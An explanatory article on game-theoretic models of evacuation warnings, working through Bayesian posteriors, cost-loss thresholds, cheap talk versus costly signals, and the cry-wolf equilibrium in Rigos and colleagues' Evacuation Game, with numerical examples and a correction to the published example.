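# When a Warning Is Believed: Signalling Games Between an Authority and the People It Warns

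## The problem of credible warnings and the ideas needed to analyse it

When a hurricane approaches a city, the mayor has to use an uncertain forecast to decide whether to order people to leave. Residents learn only whether an order comes, and each household then decides whether to go. Game theorists call this a signalling game. One player has private information and makes a move, and a second player observes the move, draws an inference from it and acts in a way that affects both. With public warnings, the first player is an authority and the second is a receiver. The authority privately observes either a threat signal or a quiet signal about the danger, and this signal is sometimes wrong.

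An authority can do harm by ordering an evacuation when no disaster follows, or by failing to order one when disaster comes. CNN reported that the first mistake sends people on long, costly trips or into shelters at public expense, while the second can lead to deaths. Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, did not order an evacuation before Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and defended the choice by saying "You literally cannot put 6.5 million people on the road." New Orleans's mayor, Ray Nagin, ordered an evacuation before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Analysts thought the death toll would have been much higher without it, and Nagin said months later that he would have given the order sooner if the National Hurricane Center's director had given a dire warning earlier.

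Residents cannot tell from the wording of an evacuation order what the mayor has seen. The mayor may have seen something alarming, or may have seen nothing much and prefer an unnecessary evacuation to the risk of missing a storm.

### What an order can reveal

An order gives residents a reason to think danger more likely only if the order would have been less likely without danger. A mayor who orders an evacuation before every storm, bad or mild, gives residents no information, however urgent the wording. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds:

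odds of a threat after an order = odds before it × (chance of an order if there is a threat ÷ chance of an order if there is none)

If the two chances in the bracket are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Suppose a threat is present on 1 day in 100. This probability, before anyone has evidence, is called the prior and written π. Suppose also that the authority has a detector that is right 90% of the time, on dangerous and safe days alike. This is the detector's precision, written τ. Over 10,000 days there are 100 threats, and the detector gives a threat signal on 90 of those days. It also gives a false threat signal on 990 of the 9,900 safe days. A threat is therefore present on only 90 of the 1,080 days with a threat signal, which is one in twelve, or about 8%. The share is this low because safe days outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a 10% error rate produces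 many more false signals than true ones.

The same count in symbols gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

probability of a threat after a threat signal = πτ ÷ [πτ + (1 − π)(1 − τ)]

probability of a threat after a quiet signal = π(1 − τ) ÷ [π(1 − τ) + (1 − π)τ]

With these numbers the second line comes to 10 in 8,920, or about 0.11%.

Residents, however, hear the mayor's orders and not the detector's signals, so what they should believe depends on the mayor's habits as well as on the detector. If the mayor issues an order after every threat signal and at no other time, the probability of a real threat given an order is 8.3%, the same as given a threat signal. If the mayor also issues an order on half of the quiet days, there are 95 real threats among 5,540 orders, and the probability falls by four fifths to 1.7%, even though the detector has not changed.

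### When acting is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule to answer questions such as whether an 8.3% probability is enough to make a household leave. Under this rule, people take precautions when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that precautions would avoid, exceeds what the precautions cost. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a user for whom precautions cost one tenth of the loss, and who should therefore act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

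A household deciding whether to evacuate should count only the losses it can avoid by leaving. Suppose it would lose 100,000 dollars by staying through a storm and 20,000 by leaving, since the house floods either way. Leaving saves it 80,000 if the storm hits. If the trip costs 4,000 in hotels and lost wages, the household should go once the probability of the storm passes 4,000 ÷ 80,000, or 5%. This break-even probability is the receiver's threshold. If an evacuation order means the probability is 8.3%, the household does well to obey, although eleven out of twelve such orders will be false alarms. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a warning system is bad or that the people who heed it are gullible.

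The authority also has a threshold, which need not equal the household's. A mayor pays for police and buses but not for the household's hotel, and may put a different value on a death or a lost working day. If both thresholds lay between 0.11% and 8.3%, the mayor and residents would agree about what to do after each detector reading, and credibility would hardly be an issue. It becomes a problem when, after some reading, the mayor wants residents to leave but they would rather stay.

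### Equilibrium and its forms

The mayor's best choice depends on whether residents will obey, and theirs depends on when the mayor issues orders. Game theory uses two ideas to analyse this mutual dependence. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that are best responses to each other, so neither player could gain by changing only their own plan.

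Signalling games need a somewhat stricter definition of equilibrium, because the receiver acts on a belief and the definition must specify how that belief is formed. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the usual one, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in *Lecture 3* of a game theory course at MIT. Applied to warnings, it requires the authority to choose the better of issuing an order and staying silent after each reading, given how residents will respond. Residents who hear an order must revise their belief by Bayes' rule, using the authority's actual plan, and then do what is best given that belief. If the plan never produces an order, Bayes' rule is undefined because it divides zero by zero, so the definition requires only that residents' response to a surprise order be a best response to some belief.

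That allowance is generous enough that residents with a threshold of 5% could assume any order followed a quiet signal. They would ignore it, and a mayor who expects to be ignored would never pay to issue one. With no order issued, nothing proves the residents wrong. As Wolitzky notes, signalling games often have many equilibria for this reason, and theorists add conditions, called refinements, to discard those that rest on far-fetched beliefs.

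Equilibria also differ in how much of the authority's private information residents learn. In a pooling equilibrium, the authority does the same thing whichever signal it receives, so residents learn nothing. Suppose residents would leave only if they put the probability of a real threat at 20% or more. Even if the mayor ordered evacuations only after a threat signal, residents who received an order would put that probability at just 8.3%. They would stay, so the mayor never issues an order.

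In a separating equilibrium, the authority acts differently after each reading, so residents can infer the reading from the act. Suppose the chance that the storm will hit is 8.3% after a threat signal and 0.11% otherwise. Residents will leave if the chance is at least 5%, and the mayor thinks evacuation is worthwhile at 8.3% but not at 0.11%. The mayor therefore orders evacuation only after a threat signal, and residents obey. They learn what the detector showed, but not whether the storm will hit.

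A mixed equilibrium, which Wolitzky calls semi-separating, lies between the two. Residents again leave if the chance of a storm is at least 5%, but this mayor fears missing a storm so much that they want the city empty even after a quiet signal, when the chance is only 0.11%. If residents always obeyed, the mayor would order an evacuation every day. An order would then imply only the prior 1% chance of a storm, and residents would stop leaving. If residents never obeyed, the mayor would have no reason to issue orders, and the few that a rare threat signal might still prompt would deserve belief. In equilibrium, the mayor orders an evacuation after every threat signal and after about one quiet signal in twelve, so an order implies almost exactly a 5% chance of a storm. Residents are then indifferent between leaving and staying, and the share who leave is just large enough to make an order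 after a quiet signal barely worth the mayor's trouble.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have two main accounts of how a player with private information can win belief. The first relies on cheap talk, which is communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such communication can be informative, contrary to a common suspicion. People respond to what they are told, and a speaker who shares the listener's interests suffers when the listener makes a mistake. Their example is a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability and is applying to a firm with one demanding job and one easy one. If a mismatch would make her miserable, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If one payoff changes so that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim to high ability, since she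 would make it in any case.

There is also always an equilibrium, called babbling, in which listeners ignore whatever speakers say, so speakers have no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is absurd when the players share a language and have no motive to deceive. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

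Cheap talk can convey part of the truth when the sender's aims differ somewhat from the receiver's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that in equilibrium such a sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose that storms vary in severity from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Residents want to prepare for the true severity, the mayor wants them to prepare for 0.05 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the miss. Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium, because the mayor would add 0.05 to each figure and residents would learn to subtract it. There is an equilibrium with two words, "mild" for anything below 0.4 and "severe" for anything above. On hearing them, residents prepare for the middle of the range, 0.2 or 0.7. If a storm's severity is 0.3, the mayor wants residents to prepare for 0.35, which is closer to 0.2 than to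 0.7, so the mayor truthfully says "mild". The mayor would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but with only two words any exaggeration is a large one. With a bias of 0.05, an equilibrium can have at most three such words, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the mayor's words carry no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist and supplied a correct one.

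The other account relies on cost. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two kinds of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. A level of education y costs the first kind y and the second kind only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* > 1. The more productive workers get education y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* < 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this model. The sorting depends on the difference in cost. Spence shows that when education costs both kinds the same, they make the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

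An evacuation order costs money, because police and emergency services must be sent out, so it is not cheap talk. The cost is the same whether the detector gave a threat signal or a quiet one, and *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models it this way. Economists call such a cost burned money. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) contrasts it with Spence's signals, because it does not vary with what the sender knows, and points out that it can still make a message credible.

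It can do so because an authority gains more from being obeyed when danger is more likely. Spence's two kinds of worker gain equally from the higher wage, so only a difference in cost could separate them. Suppose a heeded order averts a loss of 1,000 if the threat is real, and ignore for now the cost of the evacuation itself. The order is then worth 1,000 × 8.3%, or 83, after a threat signal and about 1 after a quiet signal. If the order costs 20 to issue, it is worth issuing only after a threat signal, so residents who see the mayor bear that cost can infer which signal came. *The signalling game between plants and pollinators* draws the same distinction in biology, dividing signalling models into those in which the cost differs between senders, such as Spence's, and those in which the benefit does. The standard example of the second kind is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard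 Smith devised to study begging by offspring. As *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes it, a child can send a costly signal to a parent who cannot see whether the child is needy, and food does a needy child more good than a healthy one.

An evacuation loses working days, and a mayor who counts that loss may prefer that everyone stay at home after a quiet signal. Such a mayor would have no reason to issue a needless order even if orders were free. An order can therefore be credible because the mayor and the residents want the same thing, as in cheap talk, or because it is costly to issue, or for both reasons.

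### Origins

The idea that false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings is as old as Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who cried wolf. Psychologists studied it long before game theorists applied it to evacuations. Breznitz's (1984) book on the psychology of false alarms, *Cry Wolf*, has chapters on the pacing of warnings, protective behaviour under time pressure and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm was false. Game theorists who studied emergencies mostly modelled one side at a time, such as evacuees choosing exits and routes or an authority planning security. Rigos and colleagues found no earlier study that had systematically examined how the authority's decisions and the evacuees' actions depend on each other, and they analysed both together. In their model, the cry wolf effect is a mixed equilibrium of the kind described above. The game lasts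 one round, so its residents, unlike Aesop's villagers, have no earlier false alarm to remember, and they doubt the order because they can work out when the authority would want to give it.

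## Setting up the game and finding each side's threshold

Rigos and colleagues call their model the Evacuation Game. An authority and a receiver, whom they call the evacuee, play it once, in this order:

1. Chance settles whether there is a threat. Both players know the prior probability of one, π.
2. The authority gets a threat signal or a quiet signal from a detector, such as a smoke alarm or a camera. The signal matches the truth with probability τ, the precision.
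3. The authority issues an order or stays silent.
4. A receiver who hears an order, but has not seen the signal, uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely a threat now is.
5. The receiver then leaves or stays. If no order came, the receiver stays.
6. Both players bear the costs of what has happened.

The detector's precision ranges from 1/2 to 1. Lower values are unnecessary because an authority could reverse the signals of a detector that was usually wrong.

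The authority's plan is to issue an order with probability m_t after a threat signal and with probability m_n after a quiet signal. The receiver's plan is a single probability, the compliance rate r. When an order goes out to a crowd, r can stand for the share of people who leave.

### What each outcome costs

The loss d covers death, injury and damage to property when a threat arrives and the receiver has stayed. A receiver who leaves still suffers this loss with probability p, since floodwater, for example, can catch a car on the road. Leaving also has a cost, w, such as a lost day's work. Issuing an order costs the authority c. The letters R and A show whether a cost falls on the receiver or the authority.

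| What happens | Receiver, threat | Receiver, no threat | Authority, threat | Authority, no threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, receiver leaves | −p·d_R − w_R | −w_R | −p·d_A − w_A − c | −w_A − c |
| Order, receiver stays | −d_R | 0 | −d_A − c | −c |
| No order | −d_R | 0 | −d_A | 0 |

The authority's loss d_A is the weight it gives to harm suffered by the receiver, and it may differ from the receiver's own loss, d_R. The authority bears the same d_A whether the receiver ignored an order or never got one, so a mayor faces no extra penalty for staying silent.

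### A numerical example

Suppose that the prior probability of a threat is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, that d is $1.5 million for both players, and that p is 1%. For each receiver, an evacuation costs the authority $100 and an order costs it $20. Rigos and colleagues chose these values to illustrate their model with a firm and its employees, so the $100 is a day's profit per worker. Their text describes the prior as 0.1%, but their results follow from the 0.0005 in their list of values.

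They set the receiver's cost of leaving at $200, a day's pay. Here it is $1,000 instead, which suits someone who loses wages and also has to pay for a hotel. The public radio station KRWG (2024) reported that a trip with petrol, a hotel and meals costs roughly $500 to $2,000. JPMorganChase's *Targeting disaster relief* (2026) uses $500 for a household that needs no lodging and $1,500 for one that does. *Estimating willingness to pay and costs associated with hurricane evacuation* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reviews older surveys that found lower spending, with a household median of around $200 under a voluntary order and $300 under a mandatory one, partly because many people stay with friends or family.

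$1,000 is therefore somewhat high for a typical evacuee and about right for one without relatives inland. The figure also has to cover the same people as d. If a family of three shares one hotel room, leaving protects three lives for a single bill, so it is worthwhile at a third of the probability that would justify it for one person paying the same bill.

### What the authority believes after each signal

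Let the detector's precision be 0.8, and imagine 100,000 occasions on which the authority checks it. A threat is present on 50 of them. The detector gives a threat signal on 40 of those and misses the other 10. On the 99,950 safe occasions it gives 19,990 false threat signals and 79,960 quiet ones. Call the posteriors after a threat signal and after a quiet signal γ_t and γ_n. Bayes' rule then gives:

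γ_t = 40 ÷ 20,030 = 0.1997%, or about 1 in 500

γ_n = 10 ÷ 79,970 = 0.0125%, or about 1 in 8,000

Even after a threat signal, the authority is almost sure that nothing will happen. It may still want people to leave, because $1.5 million is much larger than the other sums.

### The receiver's threshold

Let α be the receiver's probability of a threat after hearing an order. The two choices have these expected costs:

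leaving: α·p·d_R + w_R

staying: α·d_R

Leaving is the cheaper choice when α(1 − p)d_R exceeds w_R. The left-hand side is the avoidable loss, meaning the harm that leaving would prevent on average. Dividing through gives the receiver's threshold:

α > w_R ÷ [(1 − p)d_R] = 1,000 ÷ 1,485,000 = 0.067%, or about 1 in 1,500

At exactly that probability the receiver doesn't mind which, and r can take any value from 0 to 1.

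The receiver works out α from the authority's plan. If M is the issuing rate, the overall probability of an order, then:

α = π[τ·m_t + (1 − τ)m_n] ÷ M

If the authority issues orders only after threat signals, its issuing rate is 20.03% and α equals γ_t. The avoidable loss is then about $2,966, nearly three times the cost of leaving, so the receiver obeys. If the authority always issues an order, α stays at the prior, the avoidable loss is about $743, and the receiver stays at home. If leaving cost $200, the figure Rigos and colleagues used, the receiver would leave in both cases and would not need an order to persuade them.

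*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies receivers of the same kind, who abandon a safe default only once their belief passes a threshold, and uses that threshold to measure how hard they are to persuade. In its baseline, the sender wants them to act whatever the truth is. The authority in the Evacuation Game doesn't always want people to leave, because an evacuation has a downside for it too.

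### The authority's rule

The authority has to allow for the chance that the receiver will ignore it. After signal i, which is either t or n, its expected payoffs are:

order: −γ_i[r·p·d_A + (1 − r)d_A] − r·w_A − c

silence: −γ_i·d_A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the condition for an order to be worth issuing:

r[γ_i(1 − p)d_A − w_A] > c

The bracket is what the authority gains when the receiver obeys: the avoidable loss, less the authority's own cost of an evacuation. It collects that gain only with probability r, but it pays c every time. Dividing by r puts the condition in a form that is easier to compare with the receiver's:

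γ_i(1 − p)d_A > w_A + c/r

If everyone complies, the avoidable loss must exceed $120. If half comply, the authority spends $40 on orders for each person who leaves, so the avoidable loss must exceed $140. If one in ten complies, the loss must exceed $300. The authority's threshold if everyone obeys the order is 120 ÷ 1,485,000, or about 0.008%.

The same condition gives the lowest compliance rate at which an order pays. After a threat signal the bracket is $2,866, so an order is worth its $20 cost if more than 0.7% of people obey. After a quiet signal the avoidable loss is only $186 and the bracket is $86, so more than 23% must obey. As compliance falls, the authority is therefore discouraged from issuing needless orders long before well-founded ones. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models costly reassurance between hostile groups and links the two sides in a similar way. The receiver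 cooperates only if its belief is above a certain level, and the sender's best reply depends on whether cooperation is likely enough.

Compliance affects the authority's decision only because issuing an order has a cost, c. If c is zero, r drops out of the condition, and an authority that wants people to leave will issue an order however few of them listen. If the authority would rather people stayed, the bracket is negative, and higher compliance makes an order worse.

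If the detector is better than chance, a threat signal always makes the bracket larger than a quiet signal does. An authority willing to issue an order after a quiet signal therefore always issues one after a threat signal, so a single number, the issuing rate M, describes its whole plan. In the example, an authority with a rate below 20.03% issues no order after some threat signals, while one with a higher rate is over-issuing, because it also issues orders after some quiet signals.

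### Where the two sides part

Both players want an evacuation after a threat signal. After a quiet one they disagree:

| What the authority has seen | Probability of a threat | Avoidable loss | Authority, if obeyed (needs $120) | Receiver (needs $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat signal | 0.1997% | $2,966 | leave | leave |
| No signal yet | 0.05% | $743 | leave | stay |
| Quiet signal | 0.0125% | $186 | leave | stay |

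These dollar figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a real evacuation. Under these figures, the players disagree whenever the avoidable loss is between $120 and $1,000. A quiet signal puts the loss in that range, so the authority has a reason to issue an order that the receiver would not want to follow if it knew what the authority knows.

The two players agree about the danger and the value of a life. They disagree because leaving costs the receiver $1,000 and costs the authority $120, including orders.

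The authority can also have more to lose from an evacuation than the people it warns. Rigos and colleagues suggest that after a terrorist threat in an airport or a railway station, travellers lose little by walking out, while the authority has to answer for the disruption politically and legally. They expect no cry wolf effect in such places, because the authority is reluctant to order an evacuation and any order it does issue therefore deserves belief. They put the Costa Concordia, the cruise ship whose captain allegedly failed to order an evacuation in time, among the cases in which evacuees lose more by leaving than the authority does. But a captain who delays looks more like the airport official, who is reluctant to order people out.

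### Whether the authority counts the receiver's costs

The two sides disagree after a quiet signal only because w_A includes so little of the receiver's $1,000. If the authority counted all of it on top of its own $100, it would need an avoidable loss of $1,120 and would issue orders only after threat signals. Counting about $66 of the $1,000, or 7 cents in the dollar, would be enough to raise the required loss above $186 and stop the authority from issuing orders after quiet signals.

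Evidence from hurricanes suggests that which costs are counted matters a good deal in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, estimated that US counties under evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similar counties without them, but also lower incomes and employment into the second year after the storm. Judged on mortality benefits alone, 64% of the orders issued from 2016 to 2022 were justified. When the lasting economic losses were included, only about a quarter were, although the largest orders still had benefits far above their costs.

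Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, give a risk-neutral manager much the same rule as the game does: issue an order when the expected deaths avoided are worth more than the evacuation costs. Using mobile-phone records of people's movements, they estimated that the evacuation for Hurricane Nicole in 2022 cost $97 million. The storm's five deaths came to $56 million at the value they placed on a life. They don't conclude that too many people left, because nobody knows how many would have died if they had stayed. In the game, the manager needs to know the avoidable loss, but the death toll measures only the loss that remained after the evacuation.

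Their estimate of the cost to residents is also far below $1,000, at about $11 a person under mandatory orders, because it averages over the whole population and covers travel but not food or lodging. A manager who used it as w_R would think residents needed very little persuading.

Officials may not be weighing society's costs at all. *Trade-offs in a Tempest* models local officials who depend on groups with different preferences and who set their evacuation threshold by the anticipated costs of a needless order and of a missed storm. NYU Stern's summary of the study adds that the costs of each error fall unevenly on those groups. w_A and d_A then depend partly on whom an official listens to, so a resident interpreting an order has to guess at that as well.

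### How a value of life enters the loss

Economists estimate the value of a life by adding up what many people would pay to escape a small risk, not by asking what one person would pay to escape certain death. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a million people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Together they would pay $100 million to prevent an average of one death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. The method fits the game well because the game's players also decide about small probabilities.

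The $1.5 million in the example is low compared with the official American value of a life, which the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. But d is the loss from staying when a threat arrives, and it equals the value of a life only if everyone who stays dies. If about one in ten did, d would be about $1.4 million.

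Suppose instead that staying meant certain death and both players used $14.2 million. The avoidable loss after a quiet signal would rise to about $1,758. Receivers would then want to leave even if they knew the signal was quiet, and the conflict would disappear. If the authority alone used the higher figure, the conflict would get worse. The authority would want to issue an order after a quiet signal if more than about 1.2% of people obeyed, down from 23%, while receivers would be no more willing to leave than before.

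Each side's threshold depends on a ratio of costs to loss, so multiplying all of a player's dollar amounts by ten leaves that player's threshold unchanged. An authority and a receiver who place different values on a life can therefore still agree about when to leave, if their estimates of the cost of leaving differ by the same factor.

### Leaving without an order

In Rigos and colleagues' model, the receiver can leave only if ordered to. They have in mind people nowhere near the fire, who would have no reason to leave on their own. Real residents often leave without an order, and planners call departures from areas outside the official zone "shadow evacuation".

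The restriction does no harm in the example. Silence never raises the probability of a threat above the prior, so the avoidable loss after silence is at most $743, and a receiver for whom leaving costs $1,000 would stay anyway. The restriction would bind if leaving cost $200, because receivers would want to leave based on the prior alone if the authority never issued orders, and the rules of the game would forbid it.

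The restriction matters more when receivers have evidence of their own. During the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, people in the building that had been hit were told to stay, and Rigos and colleagues note that some saved their lives by deciding for themselves. In their game, the authority can stay silent but cannot tell people to stay, and receivers have no evidence of their own, such as the smell of smoke.

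### What the receiver has to know

A receiver needs to know how precise the detector is to work out what an order means. Rigos and colleagues assume that both players know the precision, but concede that an evacuee is aware of it only "to a certain extent". With the example's other numbers, a receiver who thought the detector was right less than about 57% of the time would ignore an order even if the authority issued orders only after threat signals, and even though the detector's actual precision is 0.8. An authority that buys a better detector without telling anyone therefore gets better information, but its orders become no more credible.

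The receiver also has to know the authority's costs. Someone who wrongly believed that the mayor counted every hotel bill as a cost would obey each order, taking it as proof of a threat signal. The mayor could exploit this mistake, at least for a while.

### One receiver or many

A single receiver with a known threshold either obeys or doesn't, except at the exact point of indifference, but a city contains households with different thresholds. JPMorganChase found that 40% of Louisiana households with incomes below $50,000 had $1,500 in emergency savings when Hurricane Ida struck in 2021, compared with 75% of those with incomes above $100,000. A household that can't pay for a hotel may stay however credible the order is. Compliance of 60% could therefore mean that people half believe the mayor, or that everyone believes the mayor but 40% can't afford to leave.

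In *Optimal evacuation-decisions*, Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues model a flood whose danger rises and falls over time, with two groups of residents who are exposed to different degrees. Rigos and colleagues use only one receiver and one decision. They also leave out neighbours who copy one another, police who remove people who refuse to leave, and workers who would reduce the danger by staying, as they might at a nuclear power plant.

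## Solving the game: which equilibria exist and when

Solving the game means finding a plan for the authority and a plan for the receiver that are best responses to each other. An order is worth more to the authority after a threat signal than after a quiet one, by $2,780 times the compliance rate, so an authority willing to issue an order after a quiet signal must strictly prefer to issue one after a threat signal. It therefore issues orders after quiet signals only if it also issues one after every threat signal, which means the issuing rate M describes its whole plan. In the example, a rate of 10% means orders after half of the threat signals and none of the quiet ones, and a rate of 60% means orders after every threat signal and half of the quiet ones.

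In their survey *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) call this kind of pattern single-crossing. A sender's "type" is whatever the sender privately knows. If one type finds a costlier message worth sending for the response it brings, every higher type finds it strictly worth sending. The Evacuation Game has two types, an authority that has seen a threat signal and one that has seen a quiet signal, and the authority that has seen the threat signal is always more eager to issue an order.

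### How over-issuing dilutes an order

Let y_t and y_n be the overall chances of a threat signal and a quiet signal. While M is no higher than y_t, every order follows a threat signal, so the receiver's posterior α is γ_t. Above that point, orders are a mixture. A share y_t ÷ M of them follow threat signals and the rest follow quiet ones, so α is the average of γ_t and γ_n with those weights:

α = γ_n + y_t(γ_t − γ_n) ÷ M

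Rigos and colleagues write the same formula with π(1 − π)(2τ − 1) ÷ y_n in place of y_t(γ_t − γ_n), and the two expressions are equal. In the example it gives:

| Issuing rate (M) | Share of quiet signals followed by an order | Probability of a threat after an order (α) | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 0% | 0.200% | $2,966 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.137% | $2,042 |
| 40% | 25% | 0.106% | $1,578 |
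| 60% | 50% | 0.075% | $1,114 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.059% | $882 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.050% | $743 |

A graph of α against M would be flat up to 20%, then fall steeply and level off as it approached the prior. Increasing orders from 20% to 40% of occasions takes the posterior more than three fifths of the way down to the prior. The first percentage point of over-issuing lowers it more than twenty times as much as the last one does. An authority whose orders have always followed threat signals therefore loses much more credibility from a few needless orders than one that already issues them on most occasions.

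The posterior after an order never falls below the prior of 0.05%, and it equals the prior if the authority issues an order every time. Even an order that carries no information about danger isn't evidence of safety, because the authority never issues orders more readily after a quiet signal. A receiver who would leave at the prior will therefore obey any order, however indiscriminately the authority issues them.

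### Who would act on what

Which equilibrium arises depends on where the receiver's threshold, k_R, and the authority's threshold, k_A, fall relative to γ_n, π and γ_t.

| | Authority wants an evacuation after neither signal (k_A above γ_t) | Authority wants one after a threat signal only (k_A between γ_n and γ_t) | Authority wants one after either signal (k_A below γ_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver won't leave even after a certain threat signal (k_R above γ_t) | No orders | No orders | No orders |
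| Receiver would leave after a threat signal but not at the prior (k_R between π and γ_t) | No orders | Selective orders, always obeyed | Cry wolf |
| Receiver would leave at the prior (k_R below π) | No orders | Selective orders, always obeyed | Constant orders, always obeyed |

Rigos and colleagues list eleven kinds of equilibrium. Five require an exact coincidence, such as a receiver's threshold precisely equal to the prior, and a sixth requires the receiver to hold one exact belief about an order that never comes. The paper sets these six aside because the slightest change in a cost or a belief would eliminate them. The remaining equilibria, called generic, are the four kinds in the table. Some cells of the right-hand column also allow an equilibrium with no orders, which needs separate treatment because it depends on what receivers would think if an order came unexpectedly.

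The top row is the simplest to derive. Suppose leaving would cost a hospital patient $3,500. At most, the patient could infer from an order that the authority had received a threat signal. The avoidable loss would then be $2,966, which is less than the cost of leaving, so the patient stays whatever the authority's plan is. The authority foresees this and issues no order, which saves it $20.

In the left-hand column, the authority is reluctant to order an evacuation, although everyone would obey. If an evacuation would cost it $4,000 per person, it wouldn't order one even after a threat signal. Rigos and colleagues find this case implausible because they think such an authority wouldn't have the option of ordering an evacuation. But it might keep that option for a more serious danger.

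An authority will issue selective orders only if it wants an evacuation after a threat signal and not after a quiet one. One example is the authority that counts all of the receiver's $1,000 and so needs an avoidable loss of $1,120 before it wants an evacuation. An order then proves that the authority saw a threat signal, so the receiver leaves (r = 1), and the authority has no reason to change its plan. Rigos and colleagues call this selective equilibrium the ideal situation.

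In another equilibrium, the authority always orders the receiver to leave, and the receiver always obeys. Suppose leaving costs the receiver only $500. If the order goes out every time, the avoidable loss stays at $743, so the receiver leaves. The authority needs an avoidable loss of only $120 to issue the order, and the loss is $186 even after a quiet signal. Neither player therefore gains by changing strategy. The order carries no information because the authority issues it whatever the signal. The receiver would choose to leave at the prior anyway, but the rules of the game don't allow leaving without an order.

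### The cry-wolf equilibrium

When leaving costs $1,000, the running example belongs in the remaining cell, because the receiver would leave after a threat signal but not at the prior, and the authority wants an evacuation after either signal.

If everyone obeyed, the authority would gain $66 by issuing an order after a quiet signal. It would therefore issue orders all the time, and receivers would stop leaving. If nobody obeyed, it would issue no orders. So if the authority issues orders, receivers must obey only some of the time, which they will do only if they are indifferent between leaving and staying.

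Their indifference fixes the authority's issuing rate. Setting α equal to k_R in the dilution formula gives:

M = y_t(γ_t − γ_n) ÷ (k_R − γ_n) = 0.0375% ÷ (0.0673% − 0.0125%) = 68%

An issuing rate of 68% is above 20% and below 100%, so the authority issues orders after all of its threat signals and some of its quiet ones, about 60% of them. It will do something only some of the time if it, too, is indifferent. The compliance rate must therefore make an order after a quiet signal worth exactly its cost:

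r = c ÷ [γ_n(1 − p)d_A − w_A] = 20 ÷ (186 − 100) = 23%

At that rate, issuing an order after a threat signal still yields a gain of about $649, so the authority doesn't need to change any part of its plan. The whole arrangement holds when k_A is below γ_n and k_R is between π and γ_t.

Over 100,000 occasions, the authority issues about 68,400 orders, of which 46 precede a real threat. That is 0.067%, the receiver's threshold.

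The authority's extra orders make receivers leave less often and at worse times. Rigos and colleagues say that the authority issues these orders to make the receiver leave more often, which correctly describes its temptation. If receivers could count on orders only after threat signals, they would leave on about 20,000 occasions and be away for 40 of the 50 threats. In the cry-wolf equilibrium, the authority issues more than three times as many orders, but receivers leave on about 16,000 occasions and are away for fewer than 11 of the threats.

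In this equilibrium, each player's behaviour depends on the other player's costs rather than its own. The receiver's threshold appears in the formula for M, and the authority's costs appear in the formula for r. Subsidising people who obey therefore does not raise compliance in the model, contrary to common sense. Suppose a national government gives everyone who obeys an order a hotel voucher worth $200, which lowers the cost of leaving to $800. The compliance rate stays at 23%, but the authority's issuing rate rises from 68% to 91% because receivers will now tolerate less informative orders. If the cost of leaving instead rises to $1,500, compliance is still 23%, but the authority issues orders on only 42% of occasions.

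The voucher costs the government an average of $42 per occasion and makes no one better off. The receiver is still indifferent between leaving and staying, and the cost of staying hasn't changed. The authority is still indifferent about issuing orders after quiet signals, and it gets the same compliance as before after threat signals. A larger voucher of $300 would bring the cost of leaving below $743 and move the game to the bottom row of the table, where the authority issues orders every time and everyone obeys.

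These results assume that both sides have had time to adjust. Just after the voucher comes in, while the authority is still issuing orders at the old rate, everyone ought to leave. Compliance falls back only as the authority responds by issuing more orders and receivers notice the increase.

### A correction to the published example

The lower limit on k_R in the cry-wolf conditions is the prior, π. Receivers never learn that the signal was quiet, so at worst an order leaves their belief in a threat at the prior. A receiver with a threshold between γ_n and π therefore obeys even constant orders and can never be indifferent. In the manuscript that *Physica A* accepted in 2019, Rigos and colleagues make the understandable mistake of putting the lower limit at γ_n. They require a receiver who would leave after a threat signal and stay after a quiet one, so that the two sides' interests conflict.

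The mistake affects the numerical illustration in the manuscript. It sets the receiver's cost of leaving at $200, which makes the threshold 0.0135%, and it reports three regimes as the detector improves:

| Precision | Avoidable loss after a quiet signal | Manuscript's prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $318 | Constant orders, always obeyed | The same |
| 0.8 | $186 | Cry wolf | Constant orders, always obeyed |
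| 0.9 | $83 | Selective orders, always obeyed | The same |

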